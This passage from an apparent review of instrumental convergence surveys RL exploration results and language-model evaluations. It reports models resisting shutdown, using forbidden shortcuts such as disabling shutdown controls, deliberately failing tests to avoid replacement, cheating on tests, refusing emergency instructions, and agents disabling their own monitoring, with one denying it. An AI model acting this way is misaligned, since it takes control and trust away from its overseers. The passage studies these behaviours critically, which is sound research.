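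The researchers also hid the signal that normally marks the end of an episode for the learning algorithm. With that signal, any steady positive reward encourages an agent to survive, as the constant term in DIAYN's reward does. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that earns 1 point for every step it is alive can get a high score in Breakout without any other guidance. Without the signal, dying is a step like any other, and the agent next sees the start of the game.

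The agents learned to avoid dying anyway. Death took them back to scenes they had seen many times and could predict well, where they earned less reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step in a new part of a game and 0.1 per step in the opening scenes, and needs 50 steps to get back after dying. With γ = 0.99, each death reduces its discounted return by about 36. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated the longer the agent keeps hitting them, and losing the last life restores the familiar original wall.

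Similarly, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a Super Mario Bros. agent trained only on curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it got no reward for doing so. With much more training, Burda and colleagues' agent discovered 11 levels.

This is some of the best evidence that an agent can learn to survive as a means to something else, because the designers didn't reward survival and had removed the usual hidden incentive for it. But the agents' reason to survive depended on where they restarted after dying. If each death led to a place the agent had never seen, the same reward would encourage dying. Burda and colleagues kept the games' normal restarts, so they didn't test this.

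A restart is also much less serious than the permanent shutdown in Turner and colleagues' theorem. The agent can replay the game to get back to where it was, so for a far-sighted agent death is mostly a delay. A curious agent that avoids restarts has learned that the start of the game offers little that is new. It has never experienced a permanent end, so it has no data about one.

### Agents that seek out danger

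Novelty can also draw an agent towards danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a different measure of novelty, called RND. A network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error serves as the measure of novelty because it is large for images unlike those the second network has trained on.

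In one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the RND bonus spiked when the agent picked up an object, got past a difficult obstacle, narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life. After collecting all the points they could reliably get, agents that also received the game's reward often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges.

Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents did this because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in their experience. In Breakout, an agent reaches new scenes by staying alive, whereas being next to a skull is already an unusual scene. The same kind of reward can make an agent cautious in one game and reckless in another, so its caution doesn't show that it values its life in general.

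Exploration also depends on how training treats death. Burda and colleagues trained some RND agents without the game's reward, and these agents explored fewer rooms when the sum of novelty bonuses stopped at "game over" than when it continued into the next game. The researchers explain this with the example of a player considering a risky move to reach a secret room. The player may never try it if failure ends all future reward, but a player who can start again loses only the time it takes to get back.

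### Keys that open doors, and keys spent too soon

The RND agents without a game reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. Their game scores also rose, because reaching some of the new rooms requires a key. For these agents, the key was a means to an unrelated goal, since they got no game reward for picking it up but it gave them access to more novelty. Their scores didn't stay high, because the agents had no reason to keep picking up and using objects once this had become repetitive.

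The agents could have picked up the key because doing so was new, without connecting it to the door. A novelty bonus for the act itself fades with repetition, whereas empowerment around the key stays high in Mohamed and Rezende's world.

The end of the level is a harder test of resource use. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors in a row, so to get in, the agent has to save two keys and leave two of the other four doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. As with the lost key in the two-room example, the agent can't get a used key back.

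Agents trained on both the game's reward and the RND bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms but only occasionally completed the level. The RND bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the points for using them, and the agents rarely found the right strategy by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can help an agent explore the effects of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but can't coordinate decisions over a long period. Saving the keys would have kept more options open and eventually earned more reward. The agents spent them anyway, which is evidence against the pursuit claim for these agents, though a stronger planner might have saved them.

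### What agents collect in Crafter

Crafter is a better test of collecting, because its materials build on one another. The player uses wood to make a table, makes a pickaxe at the table to mine stone, and eventually makes better tools to mine iron and diamonds. In his 2021 paper, Hafner trained some agents with the game's reward and others without it, for a million steps each. The reward-free agents used RND or Plan2Explore, which learns a model of the world and plans to reach states that are expected to improve the model. Among the agents trained with the reward, DreamerV2 performed best.

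The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent achieved something at least once. The human experts had read the instructions and practised for up to several hours.

| | Random actions | RND, no reward | Plan2Explore, no reward | DreamerV2, rewarded | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 86.6% | 67% |
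| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Make a wooden sword | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 40.2% | 45% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Collect coal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14.7% | 86% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Collect a diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

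Without any task reward, the agents collected wood about twice as often as a random agent and made wooden pickaxes around ten times as often. But they seldom used one item to get the next. Plan2Explore made a pickaxe in about a fifth of the episodes in which it placed a table, compared with about 70% for DreamerV2. The reward-free agents also collected fewer saplings than the random agent, although saplings can grow into food. An agent that sought useful items in general, or that just tended to collect items, would have collected more saplings.

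These figures show only whether an agent got something at least once, not whether it built up a stock. They also depend on episode length, since an agent that dies early has less time to find stone.

Hafner also trained DreamerV2 with the reward for 50 million steps. The agent began to dig caves and close the entrances with stones at night. Sometimes it planted many saplings and defended them from monsters, which gave it a steady supply of food. Only the first plant eaten in an episode earns a point, so planting many saplings is better evidence of resource seeking than planting one. However, food also helps the agent recover health, which the game rewards.

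### Later results from Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared Crafter agents with adults and children who played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim or shown a score. Adults did better than the reward-free agents on all five measures of exploration. Agents with a reward tailored to the game also did better than the reward-free agents on most measures.

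People who achieved more also had higher empowerment, but the amount of new information they gained was not linked to achievement. This suggests that successful players gain control over the world as they explore it. However, part of the link between achievement and empowerment comes from how Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment. They added it up over all the situations a player had experienced and counted situations with different inventories separately, so a player who had made more tools had more situations to add up.

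The newest reward-free method does better than older ones. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for reaching states that could lead to many different futures. With a perfect model of the future, the average reward for an action a in state s would be

−D[p(future state | s, a) ‖ p(future state)]

D measures how far the futures that follow this action differ from those in the agent's experience as a whole. Suppose the agent's experience is spread evenly over eight states. An action that always leads to the same state scores −3 bits, one that is equally likely to lead to any of four states scores −1 bit, and one that is equally likely to lead to any of the eight scores 0, the maximum.

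Mohamed and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. Their agent unlocked more achievements than agents using RND, two other exploration methods or random actions. In Crafter itself, their method clearly outperformed a recent one that rewards an agent for moving far from states it has already visited. They suggest that their method works better because it is based on what a state makes possible rather than on where the agent has been.

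This fits the idea that tools are worth having because they open up more possibilities. But the designers built the agent to seek a wide range of futures, much as others have built agents to seek empowerment. The method also gave little weight to distant states in Craftax, where a future state's weight fell by 70% with each further step. The agent still added up its rewards over a much longer period, so it could plan to reach a state with many immediate possibilities.

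### Survival when there is nothing left to earn

*CrafterDojo* (2025) describes an expert agent that learned from Crafter's rewards. When it was low on energy, it built a shelter on water, where it could sleep safely while monsters were around. It also placed stones to block arrows.

Without a penalty for dying, however, the expert ended its episodes early once it could unlock no more achievements. With a large penalty, it lived longer and unlocked more achievements because it had time to find diamonds or wait for crops to ripen. This is what one would expect if survival is only a means to reward, since the agent would then have no reason to protect itself once there was nothing left to earn.

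The improvement in achievements also suggests that living longer would have helped the original agent with its own task. That usefulness alone wasn't enough for training to teach the agent to survive well enough, so the designers had to add a direct reward for survival.

### Minecraft and NetHack

Collecting items is hard in larger games even when the agent is rewarded for it. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) trained a Minecraft agent to fetch a named item and rewarded it only for that item. When the program picked the items at random and gave no bonus for exploring, the agent learned to get only 17 of 107 items, even with a success rate of 5% counted as learned. These were things it could find or make on the surface, such as dirt, saplings and wooden tools. This shows that an agent can fail to collect a resource simply because it never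 finds it, but it doesn't show what the agent would collect without a task reward.

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with many items. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), agents trained only on the RND bonus made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the layout never changed. An agent in *Motif* (2023) earned a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, but its reward came from a language model's preferences. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) measures how much gold agents collect when they are trained with this kind of reward and without the game's own. Any tendency to collect gold could come from what the language model had learned from people.

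### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal there. In one experiment, an agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, but the keys themselves earned none.

During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with four keys and eight chests, every key can open a chest, so an agent that pursues keys will behave much like one that pursues chests. The numbers were then reversed. With eight keys and four chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. If collecting the spare keys takes 40 extra steps and γ is 0.99, the delay reduces the discounted reward for the last chest to about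 0.67 of what it would have been.

Langosco and colleagues infer that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. Keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. Occasionally, it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen. It already had those keys, so at least some of the time it was responding to how keys look rather than what they do.

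The agent had come to value keys as an end, though they began as a means. This matters for the instrumental convergence thesis because such an agent could keep acquiring resources after they stop helping with its original goal. But the result came from one kind of task, in which keys always limited how much reward the agent could earn, so it doesn't show that agents with different goals would all start hoarding keys.

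The other experiments in the paper suggest that the problem also occurs without resources. An agent trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to go right and usually ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Another learned to go to the top right corner of a maze instead of to a piece of cheese. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In each case, training rewarded two goals about equally and the agent learned the wrong one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal.

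*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a newer version of the task to separate the two goals. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves almost optimally, but collects them a little too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent usually makes long detours for keys it can't use. An engineer who tested only the first kind of level could easily miss the difference.

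### Useful, or merely new and easy to see?

Agents may pick up keys and tools because these help with many goals, or because the objects are new, stand out on the screen and are where a game designer put them for players to find.

The reward-free agents in Montezuma's Revenge support the first explanation, since they needed keys to reach more rooms. DreamerV2's plantations, which went beyond what the game directly rewarded, also support it. The curious agents that avoided death in Breakout provide similar evidence for survival as a subgoal.

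Other results favour the second explanation. Novelty produced subgoals involving enemies as well as swords, and the RND bonus rose for a lost life as well as for a new object. In another curiosity experiment by Burda and colleagues, a useless television that changed channels at random greatly slowed agents' learning in a maze. The agents that chased keys in their own inventory also gained nothing from doing so.

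Game design makes it hard to tell whether an agent collects objects because they are useful or because they are new. Curious agents scored more than random ones in 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they summarised the images. Burda and colleagues think this may be because designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty often earns points. Designers also rarely fill a game with objects that do nothing. If nearly everything an agent can pick up is useful, an agent that picks up whatever is new will look like one that seeks resources.

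The experiment proposed earlier for the two-room world, with a control key that opens nothing, could be extended to separate these explanations. A program would generate mazes with two kinds of token, equally common and bright. Both would vanish when the agent touched them and add the same icon to its inventory. For each training run, the researchers would choose at random which kind opened locks. As before, the agent would learn its goal only after passing the tokens, and most goals would be outside the locked areas. Training would continue until neither kind was new to the agent, and the researchers would then measure how far it detoured to collect each kind. Finally, they would remove all the locks without training the agent further.

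| Why the agent collects tokens | When both kinds are familiar | Just after the locks disappear |
|---|---|---|
| It plans to use them | Only the working kind | Neither, if it can see that the locks are gone |
| They are new | Neither | Neither |
| They stand out on the screen | Both | Both |
| Collecting the working kind has become an end in itself | Only the working kind | Still the working kind |

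Some mazes should also contain a useful resource with no distinctive appearance, such as a plain floor tile that permanently unlocks a distant gate when the agent steps on it. If the agent still detours to the tile long after it has stopped being new, the tile's appearance can't be the reason. Researchers could test survival in the same way by varying where the agent restarts after dying. An agent that avoids death only when the restart point is familiar is avoiding places that offer nothing new. If it also avoids death when the restart point is new but restarting there costs it progress towards its goal, it has learned to treat survival as a means to that goal.

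## Subgoals proposed or pursued by language models

Language models provide a different kind of evidence because they learn from text that already explains what keys, tools and money are for. Some researchers ask a model to propose subgoals for an agent in a game. Others give the model itself a task and check whether it does things nobody asked for, such as resisting shutdown or taking extra resources.

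### Subgoals suggested in words

Klissarov and colleagues group methods for agents by what the pretrained model contributes. The model can help measure how closely the agent's behaviour matches a goal, give feedback on that behaviour, write a reward function as code, or act as the policy.

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ELLM in the game Crafter. They gave a language model a description of what the agent could see and was carrying, and asked for suitable goals. The model suggested goals such as chopping down a tree or making a pickaxe. The agent earned a reward when a description of what it had just done closely matched a suggestion, but only once per suggestion in each episode. When trained without the game's own reward, ELLM agents learned more of the game's common-sense behaviours than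 agents that explored for novelty.

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 chose each task based on the agent's surroundings and inventory, wrote code for it, and revised the code if it failed. Programs that worked went into a library for later programs to use. The agent collected wood, made a crafting table and pickaxes, and moved on to better materials. It found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. When the researchers chose tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 choose them, the agent found 93% fewer items.

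The language model in *Motif* chose the better of two short messages that NetHack displays during play, over many such pairs, and a second network learned from these choices to reward the agent. By changing the model's instructions, the researchers could direct the agent towards collecting gold, going deeper into the dungeon or fighting monsters. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several skills, including trading items for gold. A person describes each skill in words, the model's preferences provide the skill's reward, and the model writes code that determines when the skill can start and stop.

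In worlds with resources, language models propose collecting them, usually in a sensible order. This reflects human knowledge of games more than discovery. Many players have written that you need a wooden pickaxe before you can mine stone in Minecraft, and Crafter has similar rules. The prompts also contributed. Voyager prompted GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible, and its example task formats included mining or crafting a certain quantity of an item.

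The models' proposals give some indirect support to the usefulness claim, because they draw on the experience of many people who found tools worth having. Researchers could change the game's rules so that, for example, pickaxes are made of sand and wood does nothing, to test whether a model recalls useful subgoals from text or discovers them. A model relying on recall would at first keep proposing wood. The players of Little Alchemy 2 seem to have relied on real-world knowledge in a similar way.

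### Varied strategies from one language model

Language models can also learn skills without anyone describing them. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied the mutual-information objective used for simulated robots to a model that solves maths problems. They put a strategy number z in front of each problem x and rewarded the model for responses that were typical of that strategy:

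r = Σ log [p(yₜ | x, z, y₍₁…t−1₎) / average over z′ of p(yₜ | x, z′, y₍₁…t−1₎)]

Here yₜ is the next token, a word or part of a word, and the sum runs over the whole response. The ratio is the same kind as in DADS, with the next token in place of the next state. Suppose there are four strategies, and a token has a probability of 0.7 under the current one and 0.1 under each of the others. The average is 0.25, so the token adds log₂ 2.8, or about 1.5 bits, to the sum. The model also received a reward for correct answers and a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

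Varied attempts help when only one needs to be correct. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, five independent attempts succeed at least once 92% of the time, but five identical attempts succeed 40% of the time. On a set of school maths problems, UpSkill raised the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds by an average of 3.4% for Qwen 2.5-7B, without lowering the model's success rate on a single attempt. Llama 3.1-8B also improved, but a smaller model got worse. In an arithmetic puzzle, the chance of at least one success in five attempts rose by 10%.

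Shah and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the upper and lower bounds on the improvement over several attempts both rise with the mutual information. One assumption is that strategies producing different responses also have different chances of success. This excludes strategies that differ only in wording, which could otherwise earn the reward as easily as a robot can by bending its knee to a slightly different angle.

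UpSkill is the closest of these methods to option discovery, because an algorithm finds the strategies without anyone naming them. But each strategy is a way of answering a whole problem rather than a subgoal, and a maths problem contains no resources to collect.

### Asking models what they would do

In the other experiments with language models, researchers wrote scenarios and labelled some of the models' responses as pursuing an instrumental goal. This isn't option discovery, because no algorithm extracted subgoals from the models. The models had also learned from human text, which includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off. A model can therefore imitate this behaviour without working out that it is useful, whereas a grid-world agent that makes a detour for a key has no such text to copy.

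*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are more likely to pursue instrumental goals when trained by reinforcement learning directly on tasks, as with OpenAI's o1, than when trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another AI model judged the responses and found instrumental behaviour, on average, in about 43% of those from models trained directly on tasks and 21% of those from models trained on human feedback.

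The models in such a comparison differ in much more than their training method. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by testing a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The rate was 25% after the model learned from example responses and 38% after it was trained on preferences between responses. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding, and fell to 12% by the end. A larger model from the same family also had a lower rate at the end of reinforcement learning (22%) than before preference training (36%).

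More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make models express more instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct maths gives it little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. But their measurements are uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so if the model reasoned longer late in training, some responses may have ended before it proposed anything.

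The prompts are a bigger problem. One asks a model that is organising a climate conference how it would handle sceptics who might disrupt the event, and asks for subtle approaches and steps that people might not notice. A model that suggests something underhand is partly answering the question. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested the effect of wording by adding a short instruction to each prompt. One version of Qwen3-30B gave instrumental responses 82% of the time when the instruction encouraged it to preserve its ability to act, but only 3% of the time when the instruction required openness and obedience to human overrides. A benchmark this sensitive to wording can't measure how strong a model's tendency is in general.

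### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Shutdown tests measure models' actions as well as their written statements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the best-known test, in which Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

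The models' instructions to complete the problems may explain their resistance to shutdown better than a wish to survive does. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to comply. They also stopped when they were told that their system would be wiped and a more capable system would replace them. This would give an agent trying to preserve itself more reason to resist, so the finding is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the original behaviour.

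Thorstad adds that shutdown in this test prevented no serious harm, and that a single task is a weak basis for predicting what models would do in a catastrophe. The results do show that a model can try to get around an obstacle to its task, even when the obstacle is its own shutdown.

### Lessons from research on apes

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded a chimpanzee's signing systematically and found that trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

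Summerfield and colleagues focus on claims that models "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't share. They make four criticisms:

- Many of the claims rest on anecdotes, with no estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.
- Studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions.
- Researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and what would merely be following instructions.
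- Papers describe models as "pretending" or "understanding" when their results don't justify such language.

They propose a simple control for the shutdown tests, in which a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavered between the desserts, nobody would call it a threat to humanity, although wavering between finishing a task and shutting down has the same structure. They also point out that in a well-known experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to achieve its goal.

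Summerfield and colleagues respond to the likely objection that researchers are mainly worried about future models by noting that many papers make claims about current ones. They accept that examples can draw attention to a risk, but dispute that a single example is enough to reveal a worst case, arguing that only repeated tests can distinguish a stable tendency from a chance response. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are improving so quickly that a study could be out of date by the time it included every possible control.

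The criticism doesn't show that models lack instrumental goals, and the critics don't claim that it does. Later experiments that include the controls they asked for provide a more useful reply.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to submit analyses before its computer was shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. A program checked the computer's final state to see whether the model had used the shortcut.

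The models did so in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut. The researchers also ran every task in eight versions, which showed what made the behaviour more likely:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
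| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The models had permission to use the shortcut whether or not it was useful, but they almost never used it when it didn't help, so they were responding to its usefulness or to something closely connected with it. When a forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish, they used it about nine times as often as when the official route was open.

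This is some of the best evidence that language models take steps they weren't asked to take because those steps are useful. But each shortcut helped with the task at hand, and the experiment didn't test whether models would gather resources before knowing what they would need them for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In most of the cases, the model had tried the official route first.

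*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for power-seeking beyond what a task required. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer and completed 2,800 tasks. After correction for errors by the AI judge, rates of this behavior ranged from 0% to 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started on later tasks without being asked, and the researchers attributed this partly to hallucination. Acquiring unneeded resources was rare. Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tests didn't raise the overall rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 responded by openly going back to fix tasks it had failed.

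Other problems were more common. Some GPT models cheated on the automated tests, and several models refused an emergency instruction to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these instructions as attempts to trick it. Because the instructions arrived as ordinary user messages, the models may have refused more out of caution about impostors than attachment to a goal.

### Giving up access and computing power

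Rates are much higher when the task is a decision about the model itself. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asked an agent to take steps such as accepting shutdown, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own faults. An AI judge found self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes overall, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent never carried out the step the person needed.

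Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. Access and computing power help with many tasks, so instrumental convergence explains this result better than a simple fear of shutdown does. But keeping a resource is easier than acquiring one, and the basic scenarios applied several pressures at once, such as permanent deletion and a lack of supervision. The judge also counted it as self-preservation when an agent hesitated before complying or handed the decision back to the person.

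The agents' stated reasons help distinguish self-preservation as a means from self-preservation as an end. The agents cited their own fate in 37% of the cases and the task in 30%. When they faced restriction instead of deletion, cases in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which the agent cited the task roughly halved. The agents that cited the task resemble Omohundro's chess robot, which would preserve itself in order to keep playing chess.

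An agent's stated reasons can be misleading, so Zhang and colleagues also changed who or what a decision would harm. A coding agent resisted deleting its own memory in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. In another scenario, agents resisted a budget cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%). Resistance that looks like self-preservation may therefore be an attempt to protect something useful.

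Other comparisons do suggest that agents protect themselves. The agents deliberately failed a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when it would not.

### Learned from text or from reward

Training text alone can produce self-preserving behaviour, without any reward for staying switched on. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on written examples that argue against shutdown, for instance because the model would lose its unfinished work. In tests across 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, one way of writing the examples produced the strongest self-preservation.

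Training on reward can also teach a model to use means that nobody asked for. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with hidden flaws, such as a reward the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. This is closer to how earlier agents learned subgoals they weren't given, because the behaviour emerged during training on reward. But the models had already learned a lot about loopholes from text, and exploiting a flaw in one game isn't the same as gaining something useful for many goals.

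### Agents in use in 2026

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The main weakness across the studies was that artificial tests may not predict behaviour in real use, and no study scored highly on this point.

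An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside such tests. OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems. The evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had given them this subgoal. It resembles a convergent subgoal, because knowing how scoring works is useful for almost any scored task. But training also scores language models constantly, so the agents may have learned to seek information about scoring for its own sake, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to collect keys it couldn't use.

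*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two cases in which agents weakened safety monitoring while doing routine work. The agents had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission, and one falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that they may have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. If monitoring was in the way of the work, removing it was a workaround for that task. If the agents would have removed it anyway, that would be better evidence that they sought freedom from oversight for use in later tasks. We can't tell which is true from these incidents, because nobody ran the same work with monitoring that didn't get in the way.

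## Arguments from these results for and against instrumental convergence

An argument that starts from discovered subgoals and ends with a danger to people has to establish four claims:

1. **Usefulness:** Some states help an agent with many different goals.
2. **Power:** Reaching those states gives the agent lasting power and doesn't merely save it time.
3. **Pursuit:** Trained agents seek those states.
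4. **Scale:** Agents seek them to a degree that threatens people.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. A doorway is useful, but it gives a far-sighted agent almost no extra power. The keys in Montezuma's Revenge do give power, but agents used them too soon. The agent that chased spare keys through a maze was pursuing a resource, but it posed no danger to anyone. Philosophers have argued mostly about pursuit and scale, while most experiments on skill discovery are relevant to usefulness.

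### Why an agent might not pursue what would help it

In his definition, Bostrom infers that because a subgoal is useful to many agents, they are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects that inference. He writes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals won't always serve one of them at the expense of the rest.

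A defender can reply that a program trained on a single reward has no such moral constraints. That is true of most agents in skill-discovery experiments, but less true of language models. In the office tasks described earlier, models used shortcuts less often when the rules forbade them. This fits Thorstad's argument, but the rules had less effect when the models had no permitted way to finish the task.

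Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time to him. He then considers a perfectly rational, superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, this agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them acquires resources.

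Gallow does find that the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its desires, and actions that lead to more choices later. To see why later choices matter, suppose a different prize is on offer on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. If nothing favours any prize in advance, the first is the agent's favourite only one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 4/5. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

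Keeping more choices open can mean risking death. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. The agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to further choices.

The best reply to Gallow is that resources matter mainly because of the choices they allow later, so his own result should favour acquiring them. In the locked-room example, an agent with random desires about the possible end states would usually fetch the key. But it would also usually fetch a key that opens nothing, so most of the tendency doesn't depend on what the key is for. The reply shows that Gallow's agent will often collect things, but only modestly supports the claim that it will collect useful ones.

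### How much is enough?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions usefulness in the form that the claim about scale needs. Sharadin argues that if helping with a goal means making it more likely, the claim makes sense only as a comparison between two actions. Doing A instead of B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

For many goals, an agent is no more likely to succeed with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Almost any goal is more likely to succeed with extreme resources than with none, but this is dangerous only if the agent has no option in between. Sharadin reaches the same conclusion about a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely.

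Defenders can answer that some goals have no upper limit. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible can always use another computer. Sharadin responds that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what the agent wants, and that nobody has shown that most goals are like this one.

Trained agents provide examples on both sides. The Crafter expert ended its episodes early once it had no more achievements to unlock and so no use for more resources. The maze agent kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. Designers could have predicted the first behavior from the reward, but not the second, because the keys earned no reward. Sharadin's objection therefore succeeds against a claim about nearly all goals, but an agent can still learn to seek more than its task requires.

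### Choices that power can't rank

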